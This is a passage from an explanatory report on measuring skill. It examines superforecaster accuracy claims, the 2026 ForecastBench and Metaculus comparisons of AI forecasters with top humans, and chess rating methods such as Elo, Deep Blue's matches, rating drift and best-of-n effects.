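The correlation was in fact 0.3, which is decent for such short tests. If it were exact, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a correlation of 0.68 for tests five times as long, slightly above the book's 0.65. But with nine people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with every figure in the table above. The participants also spent an average of only 7.5 minutes on their predictions, so even a precise figure would be weak evidence about people who update their forecasts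 for months.

### The 30% lead over intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Book Review* repeats this claim, and *Superforecasters*, a white paper by Karvetski (2021), puts the lead at over 30%.

In a more careful statement that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock said that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 or 30 percent. The percentage is how much lower the project's Brier score was. It compares the two groups' combined forecasts, so it doesn't mean that a typical superforecaster beat a typical analyst by that much.

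The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a critical review by people with forecasting experience, the project took the most recent forecasts from selected people and gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then extremized the combined forecast, pushing it toward 0% or 100%.

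Atanasov and colleagues report that in the fourth season, the most accurate forecaster on ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median one. They also report that the project extremized a forecast by raising its odds to a power, which was 1.5 for ordinary teams that season. A combined forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising these to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 3.56, or a probability of 78%.

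Choices like these can make a large difference even when the people are equally skilled. In the third season, the project randomly assigned forecasters to prediction markets where they traded either with each other or with an automated dealer that always offered a price. The market with the dealer had a 14% lower Brier score. In the fourth season, extremizing the prices in the superforecasters' market would have lowered its score by 7%, from 0.173 to 0.161. Differences in method could therefore account for a good part of a 25 or 30 percent lead. This means the comparison can't measure how far apart the superforecasters and the analysts were in skill, though it doesn't show that they were equally good.

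Extremizing's success in the tournament may also have been luck. AI Impacts reports that one expert thought so, citing newer data. In principle, extremizing should usually improve the combined forecast a little, but occasionally make it much worse, when that forecast is confidently wrong.

Tetlock added that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin, which allows a fairer comparison, between one market and another. If the project's combined forecast and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, then the analysts' market and the volunteers' market were also about equally accurate. It would still be striking if analysts with classified information did no better than unselected volunteers reading the news.

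### Evidence from the company that sells the forecasts

The tournament ended in 2015, and the main evidence on superforecasters since then comes from Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor. Karvetski's white paper is the company's own analysis. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in showing that they are better than other people's.

Karvetski's study covers 108 questions over six years and compares 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.166, against 0.259 for the website's users. A lead of this size, 35.9%, is unlikely to be luck. Karvetski compared only forecasts made on the same question on the same day, which removes the advantage of forecasting late.

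The reason for the superforecasters' lead is less clear. The average user of the public site answered fewer than three of the 108 questions, while the average superforecaster answered 25 and updated their forecasts far more often. Some of the lead therefore reflects greater effort. That may not matter to an evaluator who wants a strong human baseline, but the comparison doesn't show that superforecasters would beat equally committed people.

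The white paper also doesn't follow the same people over time. The 219 include many of the original superforecasters as well as people the company identified later, and Karvetski doesn't report separate results for the two groups. If a company keeps adding new top scorers, its group could stay ahead for a decade even if some of the earlier picks do worse over time. Karvetski also doesn't say whether any of the newcomers were chosen partly for their results on the same 108 questions used to score them.

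Combining forecasts narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.146, which was 25.1% better than the public's 0.195. The average individual superforecaster was only about 15% ahead of the public's combined forecast.

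## Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

Two public projects regularly compare AI systems with top human forecasters, and in 2026 both stopped finding a clear human lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench still relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. The forecasting site Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season, but on only about 100 questions.

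### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training. A new round starts every two weeks and now has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as stock prices, interest rates and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

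The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, who had nine days to work on 200 questions. Each person first answered 20 random questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question got eight forecasts on average. The baseline, the median of those forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

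Newer models have answered different questions, which may be harder or easier. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains how ForecastBench adjusts for this. On market questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's Brier score and subtracts it from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.10 gets an adjusted score of −0.02, and so does one who scores 0.03 where the market scored 0.05.

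Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together. If superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and model B beats model A by 0.03 on the 2026 questions, then model B gets the same adjusted score as the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question. In practice, the comparison can run through several models, and each step adds error. This method also favors newer models if the older ones they are compared with get worse as their knowledge goes out of date. To limit this bias, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after the model's training data ends.

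### The July 2026 result

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Parity came a few months before that central date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.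 Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05, so all four results count as parity.

The institute says the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than outperforming them, and warns that they may change as more questions resolve. It also says the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI developer's system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that ranks new systems early. But early rankings can reverse. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

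The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had not published any results from it by early December. When Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, the ForecastBench evidence was still the July post.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. Its first objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. This favors AI if human forecasters have also improved since then, and they may have, because they now use AI too. A May 2026 review by Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A new round that allowed such tools would probably raise the human score but would no longer measure people working without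 AI.

If the superforecasters again worked without AI, a large change in the baseline would be less likely. Their skill is fairly stable from year to year, and the researchers chose them for their earlier records, so selection didn't inflate their ForecastBench scores. Luck on the 2024 questions may still have raised or lowered those scores, so a new round could move the baseline in either direction.

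If developers instead gave new models the 2024 questions, a model might know some of the outcomes or find them while searching, because many of those events have now happened. Metaculus reports that one system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions against the superforecasters' 0.111, but doesn't accept this as proof that the system matches them, partly because some answers may have leaked.

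Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", although they spent about half the experiment in a group stage. Good Judgment usually assigns at least 16 people to a question, twice as many as ForecastBench had, and lets them revise their forecasts as news comes in. Larger teams with more time would probably have scored better, so in this respect the baseline is too low to represent superforecasters at their best. The effect of updating on the comparison is less clear, because AI systems on ForecastBench also forecast each question only once per round. If both sides could update, an AI system could easily reread the news every hour.

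Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. It would take them from people who have decisions to make, and it expects AI to do worse when data is scarce or a situation is new. It points out that even some market questions are easy to look up in a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's questions would probably help the humans, and the institute itself says language models may have an advantage on dataset questions. AI developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. However, there is little direct evidence of how language models and superforecasters compare on the questions Good Judgment prefers. Good Judgment says language models haven't equaled superforecasters in its client work, but that the sample is small.

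Its best outside evidence is a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. Forecasts of 100%, 92% and 88% would earn Brier scores of 0, 0.006 and 0.014, which are tiny differences. If the cut hadn't happened, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score.

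### A crowd against a single AI system

A reader made the opposite complaint in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post. The post compared single AI models with a crowd's median forecast, which can be more accurate than any member's own. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

This objection was fair in 2025, but it applies less to Cassi's July 2026 result, which in effect compared a crowd of people with a crowd of models. The main leaderboard now lets developers combine models and add search tools. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final forecast.

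Some entries may still be single models. In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds reported in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best AI entries, xAI's Grok 4.20 and an ensemble from Cassi, tied at 67.9 on the Brier Index, against 70.6 for the superforecasters. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. If xAI's entry was one model making one forecast per question, a single model came as close to the human crowd as Cassi's ensemble did.

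### Does anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price with each market question, and some models repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Good Judgment argues that a model can score well by repeating the price, without doing any forecasting of its own.

The superforecasters also had the market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026), a reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that all 90 market questions in the human set came with a price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Giving everyone the same good starting point brings their scores closer together, which makes parity easier to reach.

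Models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without it. Their typical Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market. About 90 of them might really have been no better or worse than the market, and about two of those should appear to beat it by luck. Two entries did appear to beat it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. After a standard correction for multiple tests, no entry beat the market and 442 did worse.

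Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. Without it, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human baseline from the start. The institute highlighted Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard, which uses many of the same results, so its p-value still partly reflects the luck of being the best of many.

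The test is also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus writes that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the test scores entries against the price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 across 3,175 questions, compared with 0.084 for the earlier price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 25% scored better than the price they were shown, but only 12% scored better than the later price. The later price is a reasonable standard for anyone with web access, because they could have looked it up.

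The superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions, because the other 33 haven't resolved. They beat the market by 0.017 on those questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on a different set. The margins of error that Dominus gives for the two scores imply a margin of about 0.024 on the 0.005 difference between them. Either side could therefore be ahead by almost 0.02 on market questions, which is about as large as the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in 2025.

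Superforecasters also beat a market in a more recent comparison. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. But the races all took place on the same day, and the superforecasters had been more confident than the market about Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Much of their lead may therefore come from one correct judgment about how well Democrats would do nationally. The comparison didn't include an AI system.

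### Why the humans' score fell when their forecasts hadn't changed

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 on April 9, 2026, to 75.6 by August 10, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the drop to the way ForecastBench converts adjusted scores into the index.

On the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173. A negative number has no real square root, so ForecastBench adds the market's average Brier score on all the resolved market questions in its pool before taking the root. That average changes as more questions resolve.

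| Step | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score on the whole pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Index: 100 × (1 − square root) | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The pool had become harder for the markets to predict, which raised their average Brier score by 37% and lowered the humans' index. (One of the 57 questions resolved in July, but it barely affects the calculation.)

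Every entry gets the same addition on any given day, so the ranking on market questions doesn't change, but comparing index scores from different dates is misleading. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. In August the figures were 75.6 and 76.6, which makes it look as if the humans got much worse and AI hardly improved.

Working backward through the formula shows that the best AI system in April was about 0.002 worse than the market, and Cassi's system in August was 0.022 better. On the August scale, the April leader would have scored about 72. So AI closed the gap by improving, though luck probably contributed to the most recent leader's score.

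Dominus also checked whether the humans had an easier set of questions. Forecasters do better against the market when its price is near 50%, and the humans had a disproportionate number of questions with mid-range prices. But they also had fewer with prices near 0% or 100%, and the two effects nearly cancel. Adjusting for the mix changes their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Metaculus renews its human baseline

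Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete on new questions. In each season with a human comparison, ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks from the best on the site, answer some of the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, the Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions.

It chose the ten best bots by their scores on questions the Pros hadn't answered, then compared the two teams on the questions both had answered. This keeps the selection data separate from the scoring data. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, so the comparison is between two crowds.

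The head-to-head score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the correct answer a 70% chance, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving it 57%, and a score of −1.25 to 69%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
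| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row is calculated from that value. The Pros were ahead in all six seasons, but their lead in the last two was too small to distinguish from luck. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the change between those seasons is unlikely to be luck. The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance.

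In spring, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, the chance of the Pros winning that many would be less than 1%. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, which made up for most of the Pros' usually small advantage when the scores were averaged.

Individual Pros also did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot. In summer, four beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The summer tournament had 274 bots, so there were many more chances for a bot than for a Pro to reach the top by luck. These results therefore suggest that the best humans may still be ahead of the best single bot. But the spring ranking used total points, which penalizes bots for skipping questions. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 questions had the fifth-highest average among the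 top 20.

Small teams of bots do better than the best bot alone. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026, though the ranking was provisional and reaching the top of a field of hundreds takes some luck. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

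### How large a lead could remain?

The Metaculus results weaken the objection that AI reached parity on ForecastBench only because the human baseline was old. Metaculus compared bots with fresh human forecasts on the same questions and also found no clear difference in 2026. Metaculus says its Pros use language models too, so they may have had help from AI. That would make the human baseline harder to beat, but it would also mean the results don't show how well people forecast without AI.

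ForecastBench adds evidence from a different group of experts and a different mix of questions, half drawn from datasets. The two projects aren't completely independent, because Cassi has competed in both and some of ForecastBench's market questions come from Metaculus. But they have different weaknesses, and both show AI systems closing most or all of a gap that was clear in 2025.

Neither project has shown that AI is better than the best humans, and neither has tested AI against a large team of superforecasters who update their forecasts for months. Combining the spring and summer Metaculus results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots a score of about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. If the Pros give the correct answer a 70% chance, that range corresponds to the bots giving it between 67% and 71%.

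## What do chess ratings show about measuring skill?

Chess federations should be as well placed as anyone to measure human skill precisely. Players learn their result within hours, whereas forecasters can wait months for a question to resolve. The game has also stayed essentially the same for more than a century, while each forecasting tournament has new questions. Chess players also play often. Chassy (2023), in *Gender Differences*, found 140,367 people aged 8 to 59 whose official ratings were up to date in October 2019.

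### How Elo ratings work

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the system that most federations use. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The gap between two players' ratings predicts a player's average score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings should average 0.5 per game. A player who is 200 points ahead should average 0.76, and one who is 400 points ahead 0.91. After each game, the rating moves toward the result:

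new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

K controls how far one result can move a rating. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) sets it at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400.

Suppose a player rated 2100 plays one rated 2300, and both have a K of 20. The lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24, so a win adds 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. A draw adds about 5, and a loss subtracts about 5. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

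If the 2100 player scores 7 out of 9 in a tournament against opponents who are also rated 2100, the rating rises by 50, because the score is 2.5 points above the expected 4.5. A player who always scored at that rate would be about 220 points stronger than those opponents. The small increase is sensible because, if no games are drawn, an evenly matched player will score at least 7 out of 9 about 9% of the time by luck. A small K works much like the shrinkage in Kelley's formula.

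The drawback is that ratings are slow to reflect real improvement. If a player suddenly becomes 100 points stronger, their rating takes about 24 games to rise by half that amount with a K of 20, and about 48 with a K of 10. Newcomers and juniors improve quickly, which is a good reason to give them a larger K.

FIDE also pulls newcomers' first ratings toward 1800 by adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to their real results. With these draws, a newcomer who scores 4 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1800 starts at 1958 instead of 2040.

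### How stable is a player's strength?

Even if a player's strength never changes, luck moves their rating up and down. With a K of 20, no draws and accurately rated opponents, these movements have a standard deviation of about 42 points. Ratings among the active players in Chassy's data have a standard deviation of 365 points, so luck would account for only about 1% of the variance. That implies a reliability of almost 0.99, far above the 0.4 to 0.75 found for forecasters. The true figure is somewhat lower because the ratings of fast improvers lag behind their strength. Reliability is also lower among strong players, who differ less from one another, and the same calculation gives about 0.91 for men rated 2000 or above.

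True strength changes slowly in adulthood. In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional games with the best moves according to a chess program. They followed the same players at different ages and found that performance rises, levels off and then declines. A media release on Scimex, a science news site, gives the peak age as the mid-thirties. Chassy cites two other estimates, 39 and about 44.

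Some players stay near the top for much longer. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, was rated 2762 in July 2000 and 2753 in October 2020, when he was 50. He is an extreme case, and studies disagree about whether strong players generally age better. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* notes that researchers using FIDE data found a smaller late decline among experts. The paper itself reports that in German data, experts lose more than weaker players at first, but their decline levels off in later years.

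The engine comparison can also show improvement across all players, which ratings can't. A rating measures a player against current opponents, so if everyone improves equally, no rating changes. Strittmatter and colleagues measured every generation against the same engine and found that players improved over the twentieth century and reached a given level younger. An expert baseline from decades ago could therefore be out of date simply because people have improved.

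### What did Deep Blue's win prove?

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion. Deep Blue lost the first game, won the second, drew the next three and won the last.

Deep Blue's average score in its six games against Kasparov was 0.583, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. The results had a standard deviation of about 0.34, which divided by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14. A rough 95% interval for Deep Blue's long-run score therefore runs from 0.31 to 0.86, which corresponds to a rating difference of about −140 to +310 points. Kasparov could have been clearly stronger or much weaker than Deep Blue. Even this interval is too narrow, because six games are too few to estimate the spread of results well. The usual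 correction for small samples widens it to about −250 to +660 points.

Kasparov had won their first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2. The table shows the results of the same rough method for that match and the main contests that followed.

| Contests | Computers' score | Rating difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1996 | 2 of 6 | −120 | −580 to +90 |
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5 of 6 | +58 | −140 to +310 |
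| Three drawn matches against Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, 2002–2003 | 9 of 18 | 0 | −110 to +110 |
| Four events against leading players, 2004–2006 | About 26 of 36 | About +160 | +80 to +260 |

Neither Deep Blue match shows whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was stronger. The two results also differ too little to show that the 1997 version was better than the 1996 one, though IBM had upgraded it. If Deep Blue had kept scoring at its 1997 rate, it would have needed about 65 games for the confidence interval for the rating difference to exclude zero. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the machine, so no one could play those games.

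The match conditions also favored Deep Blue. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but he had no access to Deep Blue's recent ones. The rules also let the developers modify the program between games. Longer matches would have narrowed the interval but not removed those advantages.

The contests from 2004 to 2006 gave the first clear answer. They involved several programs and several players, and some of the players were well below the world champion's level, so the 160-point figure applies to leading programs as a group. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, 5.5 to 0.5. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4 to 2, although he lost one game by overlooking an immediate checkmate.

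In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

Once one side wins almost every game, a match can show who is better but not by how much. FIDE's conversion table lists a perfect score as an 800-point lead by convention, but the real gap could be any size. One way to keep measuring is to give the human a head start. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat a leading program, Komodo, by 5 to 1 in a match where Komodo started each game without one of its knights.

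### Why a rating means little outside its pool

Ratings are comparable only among players linked by games, directly or through shared opponents. Without those links, the same player can get very different ratings against different groups of opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a neural network on evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The network chose its moves without searching through possible continuations. On the website Lichess, its rating in blitz, where each player has a few minutes per game, was 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots.

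The same network was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. If both ratings were on one scale, a 2895 player would average about 0.97 points per game against a 2299 player. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to win from winning positions. Bots may also be better at punishing its occasional tactical mistakes. Finally, few humans on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may be on different scales.

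The third explanation wouldn't require the network to play differently against bots. Comparing ratings across the pools would also rank the players in the wrong order. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move, was rated 2713 against bots, while the network was rated 2895 against humans, which makes the network look 182 points better than its teacher. When Ruoss and colleagues had the programs play one another, Stockfish finished 412 points ahead.

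Even within one pool, ratings can be unreliable when players face few different opponents. The Lichess bots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) played only other bots, and there were so few weak bots that the same pairs met repeatedly. A rating earned mostly against two or three opponents partly reflects how well a bot's style suits those opponents.

The strongest chess engines have their own rating list. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Programs that don't search have also improved. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its immediate preference among moves. Stockfish is clearly better than every human, but we can't measure the gap by subtracting a grandmaster's FIDE rating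 from 3652, because the two ratings come from separate lists.

Changing the time limit also changes the scale. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of game, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains, and FIDE has separate lists for standard, rapid and blitz chess. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players in Germany* gives Vincent Keymer 2762 in standard chess and Matthias Bluebaum 2695, but in blitz Bluebaum leads 2634 to 2621. Keymer's lower blitz rating doesn't mean he plays blitz 141 points worse than standard chess, because the scales differ. The change in the two players' order is more informative, though Bluebaum's 13-point blitz lead could easily be luck.

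Time limits affect comparisons with computers too. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Anand, then second in the world, by 5 to 3. It won the four blitz games by 3 to 1 and two slightly slower ones by 1.5 to 0.5. Anand won the two games at normal tournament speed by 1.5 to 0.5. Two games are weak evidence, but the overall score clearly depended on how many games the organizers scheduled at each speed.

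### How ratings drift

The scale can also shift within one pool. Suppose a child rated 1400 already plays at the level of 1700. The child will take rating points from opponents, and if many such children join, established players' ratings will fall even though their skill hasn't.

According to Krunic (2024), in *Will it become fair enough?*, if ratings work properly, a player rated 1658 should have the same chances against one rated 1398 as a player rated 2658 has against one rated 2398. In March 2024, FIDE increased every standard rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000 and raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400.

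The adjustment moved Krunic's two lower-rated players to 1795 and 1639, shrinking the gap between them from 260 points to 156. The stronger player's expected score against the other fell from 0.82 to 0.71, though neither player had changed. If FIDE's correction was right, the old ratings had exaggerated the difference in skill between the two players.

A chess program that played as well as people rated 1400 in February 2024 matched people rated 1640 in March without playing any better. Comparing a newer program's March rating with the older one's February rating would have overstated progress by 240 points. ForecastBench's index had a similar problem when the superforecasters' score fell without any new forecasts.

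### How the number of players affects the best score

A group's top score depends on the group's size as well as its skill, which is called the best-of-n effect. In *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009) used this effect to explain why the 100 best German men had higher ratings than the 100 best German women. Only about 6% of the players were women, and Bilalić and colleagues calculated that 96% of the gap would be expected from this difference in numbers alone.

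Molas (2023), in *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess*, describes the method, which fits one normal distribution to all the ratings, then calculates the expected highest rating, second-highest rating and so on in random samples the size of each group. The results depend on how well a normal distribution describes the very best players, and it can describe them badly. Chassy's 338,892 registered players averaged 1667 with a standard deviation of 348. If their ratings were normally distributed, the best player would be expected to have a rating of nearly 3300, but no human was rated as high as 2900.

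Ma (2020), in *What gender gap in chess?*, avoided that assumption by reshuffling the real ratings of 17,899 men and 1,165 women in India, excluding juniors. The best man, Anand, was rated 167 points above the best woman, Humpy Koneru. Ma then split the players at random into groups of the same two sizes, and repeated this 100,000 times. The larger group's best player was ahead by 153 points on average, so group size alone could account for the gap. But that lead had a standard deviation of 93 points, so the comparison would probably miss even a sizable difference in skill. The average ratings are stronger evidence, and they were close, at 1434 for men and 1466 for women.

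Other researchers attribute less of the rating gap between men and women to the difference in how many of each play. Chassy reports that Michael Knapp's 2010 reply put the share explained in the German data at only two thirds, and that a later study of 24 countries found large differences between countries. Chassy's own figure for active players worldwide is 73%. Spillner (2019), in *(Why) are men better chess players than women?*, summarizes Bruno Wiesend's critique, which rejects the statistical approximations behind the 96% figure.

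Group size also can't explain a difference in averages, which some studies find. Men in Chassy's active group averaged 1651 and women 1454, though the women were 11 years younger on average. Doggers reports in *Study Reveals New Insights Into Gender Gap In Chess* that Li, Glickman and Chabris studied more than 680,000 US players and found a gap at every level. Boys already had higher ratings in their first year of competition. But when the researchers matched girls and boys by age, starting year and first rating, the two groups progressed almost identically.

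McLellan (2026), in *The Hidden Pattern*, reports similar results for 106,000 US juniors. Girls were rated 125 to 150 points lower than boys on average, the gap was present by their 25th game, and simulations ruled out participation rates as the cause. A difference in group size can still explain much of the gap between the best players in two groups, while something else, such as practice before the first tournament, explains the gap between typical players. The 96% figure is too exact for data that other researchers interpret so differently.

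If an AI developer drew 24 players at random from Chassy's registered players, the best would be rated about 2350, assuming ratings are roughly normal outside the extremes. That player would be excellent, but hundreds of points below a world champion. Outperforming the best of 24 people therefore means much less than outperforming the best of hundreds of thousands who have competed for years.

### What AI evaluators can borrow from chess

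Repeated play is the easiest part of chess rating to copy for AI systems, which can attempt a task hundreds of times. Ruoss and colleagues had each pair of programs play 400 games, and most of the resulting ratings had margins of error of about 15 to 25 points. Human experts are too expensive for that, so much of the uncertainty in a comparison usually comes from the human side. An AI system that beats an expert by 3.5 to 2.5 over six tasks has given no stronger evidence of greater skill than Deep Blue did with the same score over six games. Evaluators can at least report the margin of error. Lichess's rating system, a descendant of Elo's called Glicko-2, tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating.

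Evaluators can also have humans and AI systems attempt some of the same tasks, so that their ratings can be compared. Chatbot Arena rates only models, so a high rating there doesn't show how a model compares with a human expert. ForecastBench compares new models with the 2024 superforecasters indirectly, through a chain of comparisons that gets longer each year. Having a few experts attempt some of the same new tasks as the models would shorten the chain and show whether the human level had drifted.

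Other strengths of chess are harder to reproduce in AI evaluations. A chess master has played thousands of games with quick, clear feedback, while an expert hired for an evaluation may never have seen the test's format. Chess ratings also describe a single activity. A test of professional work may combine tasks that need different skills, so one score can hide large differences in how well someone does on each task.

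Chess also remains a useful test even though players can study millions of old games, because their opponents choose half the moves and new positions keep arising. Only 14.7% of the positions in Ruoss and colleagues' main test set had appeared in the network's training data, and most of those came from the first few moves of a game. A fixed exam repeats the same questions, so once its answers leak, a model can score well by memorizing them.

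## How consistent are doctors from case to case?

A doctor who gets one case right is only slightly more likely than average to get the next one right. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported this in their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*, and Elstein named it case specificity.

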